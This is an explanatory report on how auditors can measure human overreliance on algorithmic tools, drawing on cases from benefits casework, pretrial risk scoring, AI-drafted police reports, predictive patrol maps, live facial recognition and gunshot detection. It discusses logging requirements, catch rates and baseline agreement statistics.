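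Records of which documents a caseworker opened are better evidence, because the auditor can link them to particular errors. The auditor first lists the documents a caseworker needs to see for each type of case, then calculates the share of accepted recommendations where the caseworker left at least one of them unopened.

Suppose caseworkers accepted 1,000 renewal recommendations, 300 of them without opening the payslip. A panel checks a random 60 of those 300 and finds six in which the payslip shows that the tool used the wrong income. That suggests about 30 missed errors among the 300, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 14 to 60, all of which would count as overreliance.

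Before relying on this figure, the auditor should find out what the software counts as opening a document. Some systems display the first page in a preview pane, or copy the payslip figures onto a summary screen, without recording an opening. The auditor can easily test for this by setting up a dummy case, reading the payslip in every way the software allows and checking which ways leave an entry. This test can't show whether a caseworker who opened a document also read it.

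### Confidence, reasons and habits

If a tool displays its confidence, and its low-confidence recommendations are wrong more often, a caseworker who checks the evidence should reject a larger share of them than of the high-confidence ones. In this example, two caseworkers, C and D, each receive 1,000 recommendations.

| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Wrong | Rejected by C | Rejected by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
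| 90% or more | 600 | 30 | 6 (1%) | 30 (5%) |
| 70% to 89% | 300 | 60 | 24 (8%) | 15 (5%) |
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |

Both reject 5% of recommendations. D rejects the same share at every level of confidence, as would happen if D picked cases at random. D caught at most five of the 40 errors in the lowest-confidence group.

But D may be good at finding errors that the confidence score misses. A tool can give a wrong answer a high score because it lacks the document that would contradict it, and all 30 of D's rejections in the top group might be correct. C may follow a private rule, such as rejecting one in five recommendations when the score is low, without opening any documents. The panel should review some of D's high-confidence cases, and the auditor should check which documents C opened.

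An auditor can easily count repeated reasons by removing names, dates and amounts from the written reasons, then calculating the share of each caseworker's reasons that match another one word for word, or nearly so. A high share often has an explanation other than overreliance, such as a drop-down menu, a paragraph that the legal department requires, or cases that really were alike. Varied wording does not rule out overreliance either, because a chatbot can reword the same reason many times.

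Auditors learn more by comparing the recorded reason with the rest of the log. "Income checked against payslip" is a good reason even if a caseworker enters it in fifty cases, provided they opened the payslip in each one. If the log doesn't show that a payslip was opened, the auditor should ask the caseworker where the income figure came from.

Automation complacency should lead people to check less over time. The EDPS notes that vigilance tends to fall when a system rarely fails in an obvious way. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, a legal adviser to Massachusetts police chiefs describes how this might happen with AI-written reports. An officer checks every detail of the first few, finds dozens that seem accurate and eventually stops reading closely. The adviser presented no measurements in this 2026 warning to police executives, but an agency with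 a log can test the idea.

The auditor should count months from the day each caseworker started using the tool. If all the caseworkers start checking less in the same calendar week, a software change is the more likely cause. Suppose caseworkers opened the payslip in 92% of cases in their first month and 60% in their sixth. They may have become complacent, or they may have learned where the tool makes mistakes. If they still open it in 90% of low-confidence cases, they have probably become more selective. A fall to 60% in those cases too would suggest complacency.

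Logs also allow fairer comparisons between caseworkers than rejection rates do, because they show in every case whether the caseworker opened the payslip. If one caseworker opened it in 190 of 200 similar renewals and another in 140, the 95% confidence intervals are 91% to 97% and 63% to 76%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. There may still be an innocent explanation if the second caseworker works from paper. Comparing caseworkers also won't reveal a problem if the whole office has stopped checking.

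### Steering the tool through its inputs

The caseworker in the invented log changed an input and got a different recommendation. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found American pretrial officers who did this on purpose. Pretrial officers interview people who have been arrested and prepare a report for the judge who decides whether to release them before trial. Riley interviewed 74 people, 26 across 11 states and 48 in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the Virginia interviewees were pretrial officers or their supervisors, and 16 were public defenders.

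Virginia's officers fill in a set of risk factors, including employment and history of drug abuse. The tool adds up the points, converts the total into a risk level and combines it with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. An officer who disagrees can record a different recommendation and a short justification in the state's case system.

One officer described going back to the employment or drug answers when a defendant was on the borderline between the two recommendations, to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The recommendation usually stayed the same. In a few cases it changed, and the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. A log that stores only the final answers shows the officer agreeing with the tool in all of these cases.

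Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations, so they have a reason to avoid overrides. They can also describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court in writing without formally overriding anything, which Riley identifies as one way around the limit. The judge then learns of the disagreement, but it doesn't appear in a count of overrides.

Some differences in the inputs are not caused by steering. One officer told Riley that a defendant counted as employed from 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague in the same agency said 30. They would give different answers for a defendant who works 25 hours, although both were trying to follow the rules.

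Officers sometimes steer a tool by changing an input until the recommendation changes, then accepting it. Counting only formal rejections can therefore understate the maximum catch rate, the largest share of the tool's errors that officers could have caught. Suppose the tool's original recommendation is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and officers formally reject 30 recommendations and steer the tool in another 40 cases. Based on formal rejections alone, officers caught at most 30% of the errors. With steering included, they went against the original recommendation 70 times and may have caught up to 70%. An auditor who counts errors in the original recommendations therefore has to count steering as rejection too.

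To detect officers changing inputs to steer the recommendation, the log must keep every version of the inputs and every resulting recommendation. The auditor can then review cases where an officer changed an input after seeing the result. Corrections of typing mistakes should be spread across all fields, including dates of birth, and many will not change the recommendation. Steering is more likely where the changes are concentrated on questions of judgement, occur in borderline cases, and mostly push the result in one direction. Officers may also have learned something new, for example from a phone call, so the auditor should check a sample of the changes against the source documents.

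An officer who knows the scoring well can get the outcome they want on the first attempt, so the log contains only one set of answers. If five points lead to detention, for example, the officer can see that a "yes" on drug abuse would bring the total to five, and answer "no". An auditor may notice that unusually many defendants score four and unusually few score five, but points systems often produce uneven totals even when nobody manipulates the answers. A better test is to have a second person score a sample of cases from the same interview notes.

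Riley's interviews show that steering happens and how officers do it, but not how often. One officer said they recommended against bond in rape cases because they feared being blamed if the person offended again, and preferred to leave it to the judge to disagree. Few officers would write that in the reason field, which is a reason to treat written justifications with care.

Central scoring can remove some of officers' opportunities to influence scores. In Kentucky, state-run call centres calculate the scores with a tool that requires no interview. Pretrial officers there still write investigative reports for judges, and Riley found that these reports give officers considerable room to argue for release or detention.

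### Police reports that begin as AI drafts

When a tool writes text, an officer can accept one sentence and reject the next, so reliance shows in the edits between the draft and the final version. The main example in policing is Draft One, made by the American company Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report with bracketed gaps for missing information. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits the report or copies the text into the agency's records system.

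AI-drafted police reports can contain serious errors. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The software wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there were no threats. The officer reviewing the draft caught the mistake.

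Correcting a falsely reported threat in a draft would take only a few words, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of checking. An officer who rewrites half the draft to suit their own style may leave the false threat in place. To measure the catch rate, reviewers have to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings, mark the false statements and count how many remain in the final reports. If they find 50 false statements in the drafts and 15 remain, the catch rate is 70%. They should also look for true statements that officers deleted or changed, which correspond to false rejections.

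This requires the original draft, which agencies could not get until recently. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, found in a July 2025 investigation of Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF also found that some agencies could not even list the reports written with the tool. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could find more than 3,000 of them, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for its wording.

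Axon could still study the edits itself. Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (June 2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares the draft with the submitted report and summarises what the officer added, corrected or deleted. Axon removes personal information from the summaries and keeps them for up to seven years. Participating agencies could ask for their own results, but a summary of edits cannot reveal errors that the officer left unedited.

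The 13 March revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an option to retain original drafts, which the company had scheduled for December 2025. The option is available only to American agencies and is off by default. The software saves the draft as it was before the officer inserted it into the report, but not the edited versions between that draft and the final report. If a supervisor later corrects a mistake, the correction will therefore look like the officer's to anyone comparing the original draft with the final report.

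California now requires police agencies to keep the original drafts of AI-written reports. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *SB 524*, a law firm's summary. The law covers reports that AI drafts from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) explains that agencies must disclose the use of AI on every page, preserve the original draft and identify the recording behind it. The bill that EFF described required agencies to keep the first draft for as long as the final report.

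Draft One's default setting would therefore put a California agency in breach of the law. A second setting automatically deletes drafts along with the recordings. Axon advises agencies not to turn it on if they have to keep reports longer than recordings.

Other states require less. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a comparison of police AI rules in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah published in July, lists draft retention among California's requirements. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer and has officers certify that the report is accurate, according to EFF. The signature proves only that the officer signed, so an auditor needs the draft to learn more. A 2026 Utah bill, as introduced, would also require agencies to publish how they use certain settings of their AI tools.

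Two of Draft One's settings are meant to make officers read the report. One inserts absurd sentences, for example that an international spy network turned out to be a group of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. An officer skimming the page would notice such a sentence but could miss a false statement about a threat, which looks like every other sentence. Removing the absurd sentences is therefore weak evidence that an officer catches real errors, and planted errors that resemble real ones are a better test. Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, doubts that these safeguards are useful and says that agencies often don't use them. EFF reports that a software bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

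The other setting requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, or only warns them if they haven't. Moving words around counts as a change, so in a 400-word draft at the 10% setting, an officer can pass by swapping two paragraphs without correcting anything. An officer who corrects one false sentence may still be 30 words short. The requirement also weakens an auditor's evidence, as a minimum rejection rate does.

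Axon's audit trail also records when an officer requests a draft and signs for it, and a newer entry records when the draft is ready, so an auditor can estimate the review time. Agencies can block Draft One for certain incidents, and by default it is unavailable for felonies and arrests. If an officer is refused a draft and then changes the incident type to get one, both requests appear in the trail.

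When officers dictate or type extra details before the tool writes the draft, Axon records that they did so but not what they added, so a false sentence in the draft may have come from the officer. New user roles also lack permission to view the recordings by default, but officers in those roles can still generate drafts from the transcript. They can check a draft only against the transcript and their memory, and may have no way to recognise a transcription error.

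### A tool without a record of use

In 2014, the Dutch police began using an algorithm called RTI-G to assess who might become violent, based on factors such as age, gender and criminal record. They withdrew it in August 2023. According to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023), the police doubted that it was useful, and a spokeswoman said it was unclear whether officers were still using it.

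Without a record of use, an auditor cannot calculate a rejection rate, let alone a catch rate. If officers had been ignoring the tool for years, overreliance was not the problem, but if some still followed it, nobody could identify which decisions to review. The police also said they had only ever used the algorithm in combination with other systems, which a log would have allowed someone to check.

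It was also unclear whether the tool's results remained in people's files. An officer who reads an old "security risk" label can rely on the algorithm without opening the tool, even after it has been withdrawn. Stored results should therefore carry the date and tool version, and the log should record both when the tool produces a result and when an officer views it.

### Logging duties and staff privacy

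Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. For stand-alone systems, these rules and the oversight duties start in December 2027.

For most systems, the Act leaves the contents of the log fairly open, requiring only events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act does not explicitly require a record of which documents a caseworker opened, so an organisation that wants one should put it in the contract with the supplier.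 Six months of records is also too short for some purposes, such as detecting a decline in checking over a year.

Police forces already have a separate logging duty under Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which requires EU countries to ensure that automated police systems log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultations, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data. Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a similar list, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to log the justification.

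Consultation logs can show whether a custody officer opened a suspect's record before accepting a risk level, even if the risk tool itself records very little. However, the directive allows forces to use these logs only for checking that processing is lawful, self-monitoring, keeping data secure and intact, and criminal proceedings. An audit of overreliance plausibly counts as self-monitoring, and it also bears on whether a decision was unlawfully automated, but a force should settle whether the audit is permitted with its data protection officer before extracting the data.

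The GDPR has no equivalent list for benefits and social work. Organisations in these fields must still be able to show that they comply with the law, which is difficult without some record of what the human reviewer did.

A log of a caseworker's work is personal data about both the caseworker and the claimant. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a lawful basis and a defined purpose, must tell staff about the monitoring and may collect only what the purpose requires. Systematic monitoring often requires a data protection impact assessment before it starts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employee's private messages, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. By that standard, recording which documents a caseworker opened is much easier to defend than recording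 the screen or every keystroke.

National employment law may add conditions, such as the agreement of a staff council. An AI system that the employer uses to monitor and evaluate staff performance can itself count as high-risk under the AI Act. Calculating the share of unopened payslips in a spreadsheet would not normally fall under this rule.

Restraint also has a practical benefit, because monitoring can change how people work, as it did among the Polish employment advisers. Caseworkers who expect discipline for short review times can easily inflate them by leaving files open during lunch. An auditor will get better data by replacing names with codes, reporting results by team and agreeing in advance when anyone may look up an individual. Codes will do little to conceal identities in a team of three, so the auditor should combine small teams' results before managers see them.

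## Measuring reliance on patrol

A patrol officer gets a map with a few marked squares or an alert on a phone, and seldom clicks "accept" or "reject". An auditor has to infer whether the officer followed the recommendation from what the officer does next, such as driving somewhere, stopping somebody or carrying on as before. This is harder than reading a caseworker's log, because officers visit places and stop people for many reasons unrelated to the tool.

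### Time spent in predicted crime locations

Some police forces use software that divides a city into small squares and recommends the ones with the most predicted crime for the next shift. An auditor can define compliance as the share of patrol time officers spend in the recommended squares. Los Angeles police called time in these squares "dosage" and measured it in minutes or hours, according to an inspector general's review cited in *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022).

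Data on where officers patrol usually come from automatic vehicle location (AVL), equipment that reports a patrol car's position at regular intervals. *The Dallas AVL Experiment* (Weisburd, Groff and colleagues, 2015) evaluated its use in policing. Suppose a car reports its position every 30 seconds, or 960 times in an eight-hour shift. If an average of 240 of those positions fall inside three recommended squares, the officers spend 120 minutes of each shift there on average, so compliance is 25%.

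But the officers had to spend 300 minutes of the shift on emergency calls elsewhere. They spent 120 of the remaining 180 minutes, or 67%, in the squares. This is the better measure because it leaves out time the officers had no choice about, just as a benefits office should leave out recommendations its caseworkers had no power to reject.

Neither percentage shows that the map changed anything, since officers may already have favoured the same streets. To find out, the force can let the software produce a map for every shift but withhold it from officers on a random half of them. The auditor then measures how long cars spent in the squares that officers were never shown. This is the patrol version of baseline agreement. Suppose the software recommended the same three squares all month, with these average results:

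| Recommended square | Minutes with map shown | Minutes with map withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway station | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Warehouse estate | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| Side street | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 72 | 48 |

The map accounts for 48 of the 120 minutes. Officers would have gone to the station anyway, went to the warehouses because of the map, and ignored the side street. The 67% figure alone does not show any of this.

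If a car sends no location data for two hours, the auditor should leave those hours out and publish how many are missing, because counting them as time outside the recommended squares would understate compliance. Location data also doesn't show what officers were doing, so two officers eating lunch in a recommended square count as fully compliant.

### What officers did in Philadelphia

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. For one eight-hour shift a day, the HunchLab software picked three 500-foot squares in each district. One group had no access to the predictions. In another, officers heard at roll call where the squares were and could decide how much attention to pay them. The last two groups also dedicated a car to the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the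 other. The experiment covered property crime in the summer of 2015 and violent crime the following winter.

The cars had no location equipment, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted the car's main activity every 15 minutes. Even these dedicated cars were often outside the predicted areas. They reached "at least 50% saturation" for only 3.5 hours of the shift in the property phase and 3.75 hours in the violent crime phase, which presumably means that at least half of the observed cars were in the areas during those hours.

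Much of the shortfall had practical causes unrelated to officers' opinion of the software. Cars broke down, and officers who made an arrest were sometimes gone for the rest of the shift. Squares were also little more than a city block, and many streets were one-way, so officers had to drive out of a square to patrol it. The researchers therefore added the neighbouring squares to each predicted area when measuring crime, which makes the area around an isolated square nine times as large. An auditor who added them when measuring compliance would get a higher figure from the same journeys, and should report the figures with and without them.

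The officers' comments make the time they did spend in the grid squares harder to interpret. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, quotes one officer as saying that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life" and describes another who, with ten jobs outstanding, asked sarcastically whether he was really going to patrol the grid. A few were more positive, including one who discovered streets she had never patrolled in years of working the district. But the sceptics in the dedicated cars drove to the squares too, because their commanders had assigned them there, so for these cars compliance measured obedience to orders.

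Officers who only heard about the squares at roll call could choose whether to go, so their movements would have been better evidence of reliance. But the observers rode only in the dedicated cars, and nobody measured what the other officers did. An auditor who has location data for a whole force should separate officers who were ordered to the squares from those who had a choice before treating their movements as deference. The auditor should also consider why an officer was absent from a square, since one who left to help a colleague has not decided that the prediction was wrong.

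It is also hard to tell when a predicted location is wrong. In the five districts without the software, where nobody followed the map, the predicted areas and their neighbouring squares had a total of 68 property crimes during the shifts studied over 90 days. Even if no two of these crimes occurred in the same district on the same day, an area had no recorded property crime on at least 84% of shifts. For violent crime, the figure is at least 94%.

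The software picks places where crime is more likely than average, so a recommendation can be sound even if no crime happens there. If an auditor counted every such recommendation as wrong, nearly all of them would be wrong, and an officer who stayed away would nearly always be right. In the property phase, the predicted areas covered about 7% of these districts and had about 14% of the crime, so their risk was roughly twice the average. An auditor can check this only over months, just as a low-risk rating can be checked only over many suspects when 5 in 100 of them reoffend.

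Officers can still sometimes recognise that a single square is wrong. For example, if clerks enter the police station's address whenever a victim doesn't know where a theft happened, the software may recommend the station's own car park. Officers may also be right to doubt a square for a reason they can't know about. In Philadelphia, the software slightly randomised its choices because officers in another city had got bored of returning to the same place. This made the predictions a little less accurate, but it was meant to encourage officers to follow them.

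### Crime records that depend on where patrols went

Recorded crime is also a flawed test of predictions because patrols affect what police record. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes research on arrests for public marijuana possession in New York. After a change in enforcement strategy, these arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by the public housing police unit rose from none to 3,769, while arrests by transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. These differences probably reflect a change in enforcement rather than a move by marijuana users from the subway to housing projects.

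Suppose two squares each have 100 drug offences a month. Officers see 15 of the offences in a square they patrol regularly and 5 in a square they rarely visit. If they follow the recommendation to patrol the first square and ignore the same recommendation for the second, the records will show three times as much crime in the first. An auditor using these records would conclude that the officers knew which recommendation to trust, although both squares had the same number of offences.

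The same records may go back into the software. Isaac and a colleague applied the published algorithm of PredPol, another prediction product, to drug crime data from Oakland. They argue that such predictions favour areas the police already know about, and that the extra patrols then find offences that seem to confirm the predictions. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, also criticise the algorithm for not accounting for feedback.

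With burglary and car theft, officers who follow a good prediction may instead make it look wrong. Victims report these crimes whether or not a patrol was nearby, and a visible patrol may prevent some of them. In Philadelphia, expected property crime was 31% lower in areas with a marked car, although the difference was not statistically significant.

An auditor can reduce both problems by counting only crimes that the public reported, not those that officers discovered themselves. Squares withheld from officers are the best test of the predictions, because the map can't have affected patrols there. Public reports are incomplete too. Isaac cites survey research in which police heard about only 32% of property crimes.

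### From alert to identity check in London

Live facial recognition leaves a clearer record, since each alert concerns one person at one moment. Fussey and Murray's (2019) *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* gives the fullest public account of what officers did with these alerts. Researchers from their University of Essex project watched six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019.

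The software compared passers-by with watchlist photographs, scored the similarity of each pair between 0 and 1, and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. Officers in a control room, often a van, compared the two images and decided "on the balance of probability" whether they showed the same person. If they accepted the match, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street. Those colleagues tried to find the person and check their identity, usually from a document and sometimes with a fingerprint scanner.

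The system produced 46 alerts. The researchers set aside four that repeated an earlier alert or came before the teams were ready, leaving 42. The counts below come from their account of each deployment.

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
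| Soho, first | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, second | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, first | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, second | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts, and 14 of the 22 people they managed to stop were the wrong person. They made these errors even though they rejected the other 16 alerts, or 38%, which looks like vigorous checking next to the 5% reported for VioGén. The Dutch regulator's draft gave a threefold overestimate without a baseline. That figure may come from these counts, since the ratio of 26 accepted alerts to eight confirmed matches is about three to one.

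The counts also limit the catch rate to at most 53%. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected. The rate is highest if all 16 alerts were wrong and all four people lost in the crowd were on the watchlist. In that case, officers caught 16 of 30 wrong alerts. Officers therefore accepted at least 47% of the wrong alerts, even though they rejected more than a third of all alerts.

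Officers who judge the balance of probability accurately should be right more than half the time when they accept a match. These officers were right in eight of 22 stops, or 36%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 57%, so bad luck is a possible but not very likely explanation.

Officers rejected more alerts in later deployments. In Stratford they accepted all five alerts, all of which were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third deployment. At briefings in June and July 2018, officers heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system" and "very accurate, despite misinformation", but were also told to use their own judgement. Fussey and Murray noticed less of this overconfidence later on. They also point out that watchlists, locations and equipment changed between deployments, so the improvement can't be attributed to better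 briefings alone.

The similarity scores suggest that officers should have been more careful with low-scoring matches. In Soho and Romford, all six people stopped on a score of 0.61 or higher were correctly identified, but nine of the 11 stopped on a lower score were misidentified. With so few cases, the dividing line could easily fall elsewhere next time. A force could test it on several hundred alerts if it recorded the scores and whether officers could see them.

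### Who made the decision to stop

Officers on the street also received alerts directly on handheld devices. In the second Romford deployment, these officers themselves decided to stop someone at least five times, often while the control room was still deliberating. Two of the five people were on the watchlist. The other three were not, and according to Fussey and Murray, the control room had rejected their matches.

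The street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they did overrule rejections. At Romford, the officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed with each other. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". A second reviewer who can only turn a rejection into a stop will not catch false matches that the first reviewer accepted. An auditor should therefore record each reviewer's decision separately and count how often the second reviewer reverses an acceptance and how often a rejection.

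Sometimes an officer was right to act on an alert before colleagues had finished assessing it. In Soho, one officer was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces seemed too different in age, while a colleague had already left the van to stop the person. The match was correct, and it was the only one confirmed that day. Officers had also rejected other alerts because of age differences, and since nobody stopped those people, some of the rejections may have been mistakes.

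The 14 wrong stops count as overreliance if officers could have seen the difference between the faces. Some of the alerts that officers rejected were easy to judge, such as two where the person was of the wrong gender. The faces in the accepted alerts may have looked more alike. To find out, an auditor could mix the stored pairs of images with correct matches and show them to people who don't know what happened. The auditor would have to act quickly, because the trial's procedure was to delete the records of rejected matches within 30 days.

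A correct match can also be a bad reason for a stop. One of the eight people correctly identified was no longer wanted. The courts had already dealt with him, but the watchlist was out of date. Another person, in Soho, was a wrong match, but the identity check showed that he was wanted for something else. Officers arrested him, so a count of arrests would include this wrong match as a success.

Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the police attacked the findings. The force had seen a draft and chosen not to use its right of reply.

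### What the 2025 and 2026 figures add

The system now produces far fewer wrong alerts. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

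The force divides its ten false alerts by all the faces scanned to get a false alert rate of 0.0003%. How far officers should trust an alert depends instead on the share of alerts that are false, because officers never see most of the faces scanned. If each of the 962 arrests followed a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. That is still very low, and much better than in the trials, where 14 of 22 stops were wrong.

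The improvement is in the tool and its settings, because officers have no influence over an alert until it appears. Officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass, which would be a catch rate of 40%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 69%. That interval includes the trials' ceiling of 53%, so we can't tell whether officers have become better or worse at spotting a wrong match.

Even the 40% is doubtful. The force does not say whether officers rejected those four alerts or failed to reach the people in time. It also does not say how many correct alerts officers rejected. If officers let a wanted man pass because he looked older than his photograph, the mistake would probably never appear in the figures.

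The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten people were black. To tell whether officers also accepted false alerts about black people more readily than those about other people, an auditor would need to know the race of the six people officers spoke to and the four they didn't, and would need many more than ten cases.

In October 2025, the force began a pilot in Croydon with cameras on lamp posts, which let it monitor the images remotely instead of from a van. The IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* reports more than 100 arrests in three months, but arrest counts alone don't measure reliance. With remote monitoring, the person comparing the images may be miles from the officer who can see the passer-by's face, so the force has even more reason to record what each of them decided.

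### Gunshot alerts

Gunshot detection systems use microphones to locate loud bangs and alert the police to those that sound like shots. Overreliance can begin when an officer arrives at the scene and decides whether to stop or search somebody nearby. Driving there isn't overreliance, since a dispatcher has usually sent the car and nobody can check the alert without going to the scene.

To find cases where officers acted on the alert alone, an auditor needs to link each alert to emergency calls from the same time and place, the written report of any stop, body camera footage and a list of evidence from the scene. If nobody called, the officer found no cartridge cases or witnesses, and the report gives no other reason for suspicion, the alert was probably the only ground for the stop.

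Chicago's Office of Inspector General tried to make these links in a 2021 report on ShotSpotter, a widely used gunshot detection system. Of about 50,000 alerts over 17 months, roughly 9% led to recorded evidence of a gun crime. The other 91% may include real gunfire that left no trace, so the tool's error rate remains unknown. The inspectors could link about 2% of alerts to at least one written report of a stop, but this figure would miss any stops recorded under another incident number.

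The inspectors also found stop reports in which officers justified their suspicion partly by how often alerts occurred in the area. Officers can therefore treat someone walking through such a neighbourhood as suspicious because of earlier alerts, even when there is no new alert to link to the stop. An auditor who starts from the list of alerts will miss these cases, so they must also search the text of the stop reports.

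### Face searches and wrongful arrests

In a retrospective face search, an investigator submits an image from a crime scene, and software returns a list of people who look similar. Police usually treat the result as a lead that needs other evidence. The case file should show whether they found any. The auditor can put the image, search result, witness statements and arrest in chronological order, then look for evidence other than the search that connected the suspect to the crime.

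Evidence gathered after a facial recognition search may not be independent of it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A search had matched an image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out. The file therefore contained both a computer match and an identification by a person. But the software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone who had seen the same video was likely to pick him too.

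A 2024 legal settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based solely on a face search or on a photographic line-up that directly follows one. An auditor elsewhere can apply the same rule to old files by setting aside the search result and any line-up police built around it, then checking whether any other evidence remains, such as a phone record that places the suspect nearby.

Some errors should be obvious before an arrest. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking a few weeks earlier. Asking the victim whether the woman involved in the carjacking was heavily pregnant would have taken a minute. When an arrest turns out to be wrong, the auditor should list the quick checks that could have revealed the error and find out which ones officers made.

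Known wrongful arrests show that overreliance happens but not how often, because they come to light mainly when the person has an alibi, a persistent lawyer or both. The Washington Post looked more broadly and reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 American police departments with detailed records had arrested people after face searches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Some of those people may well have been guilty, but the officers arrested them without the checks that could have exposed a wrong match.

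To estimate a rate, an auditor needs a random sample of all searches, including those that produced no suspect. Many departments can't supply one, because investigators record a search only if it produces a suspect, or leave it out of the file entirely. The auditor can sometimes recover the missing searches from the software's access log and compare the log with the case files.

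## Comparing decisions before and after the tool arrived

An officer who agrees with a tool may have reached the same conclusion without it. Many organisations can estimate how often this happens from decisions their staff made before the tool arrived. The auditor runs the tool on a sample of old cases and counts how often its recommendation matches what the officer decided at the time. The share of cases that match is the baseline agreement.

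Suppose a benefits office runs its new tool on 500 renewals from the previous year, and the recommendation matches the caseworker's decision in 390 of them, or 78%. A year after the launch, caseworkers accept 465 of 500 recommendations, or 93%. Agreement has risen by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 19. If the two sets of cases are alike, the tool changed the decision in at least about 15 of every 100 cases. The number may be higher because some caseworkers may have moved away from the recommendation in other cases, which would offset part of the increase in agreement.

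The auditor should use the version of the tool now in service and give it only the information that was on file on the day of the decision. Otherwise the tool may use a payslip that arrived a month later. Some tools can't run on old cases. Spanish police officers fill in the VioGén form themselves, so a case from before the form existed has no answers to score. An organisation introducing a tool like this can have officers enter the data for the first few months but make their decisions without seeing the result.

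A baseline agreement rate of 78% may overstate how closely caseworkers' decisions matched the tool's recommendations. If the tool recommends "continue payment" in 90% of cases and caseworkers continue payment in 85%, they would agree 78% of the time even if their decisions were unrelated to the recommendations (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). Reporting the baseline separately for each type of recommendation avoids this problem. In this example, caseworkers would have agreed with only 15% of the "stop payment" recommendations.

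### Splitting the rise between right and wrong recommendations

A rise in agreement shows that the tool influences decisions, which is usually what the organisation bought it to do. It is evidence of overreliance only if officers have also started agreeing with wrong recommendations that they would previously have decided against. To find out, a panel has to review the cases from both periods and mark which recommendations were wrong.

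In the table below, two offices start from the same baseline and have the same tool, which is wrong in 10% of cases. Each decision has two options.

| | Both offices before | North office after | South office after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right recommendations | 84% | 99% | 94% |
| Agreement with wrong recommendations | 24% | 39% | 84% |
| Overall agreement | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 83.2% | 95.2% | 86.2% |

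Agreement with the tool's recommendations rose by 15 percentage points in both offices. In the north office, it rose equally for right and wrong recommendations, and because most recommendations are right, decisions improved a lot. In the south office, caseworkers used to decide correctly in 76% of the cases where the tool is wrong, and now do so in 16%. The tool appears to have turned a correct decision into a mistake in at least 60% of those cases.

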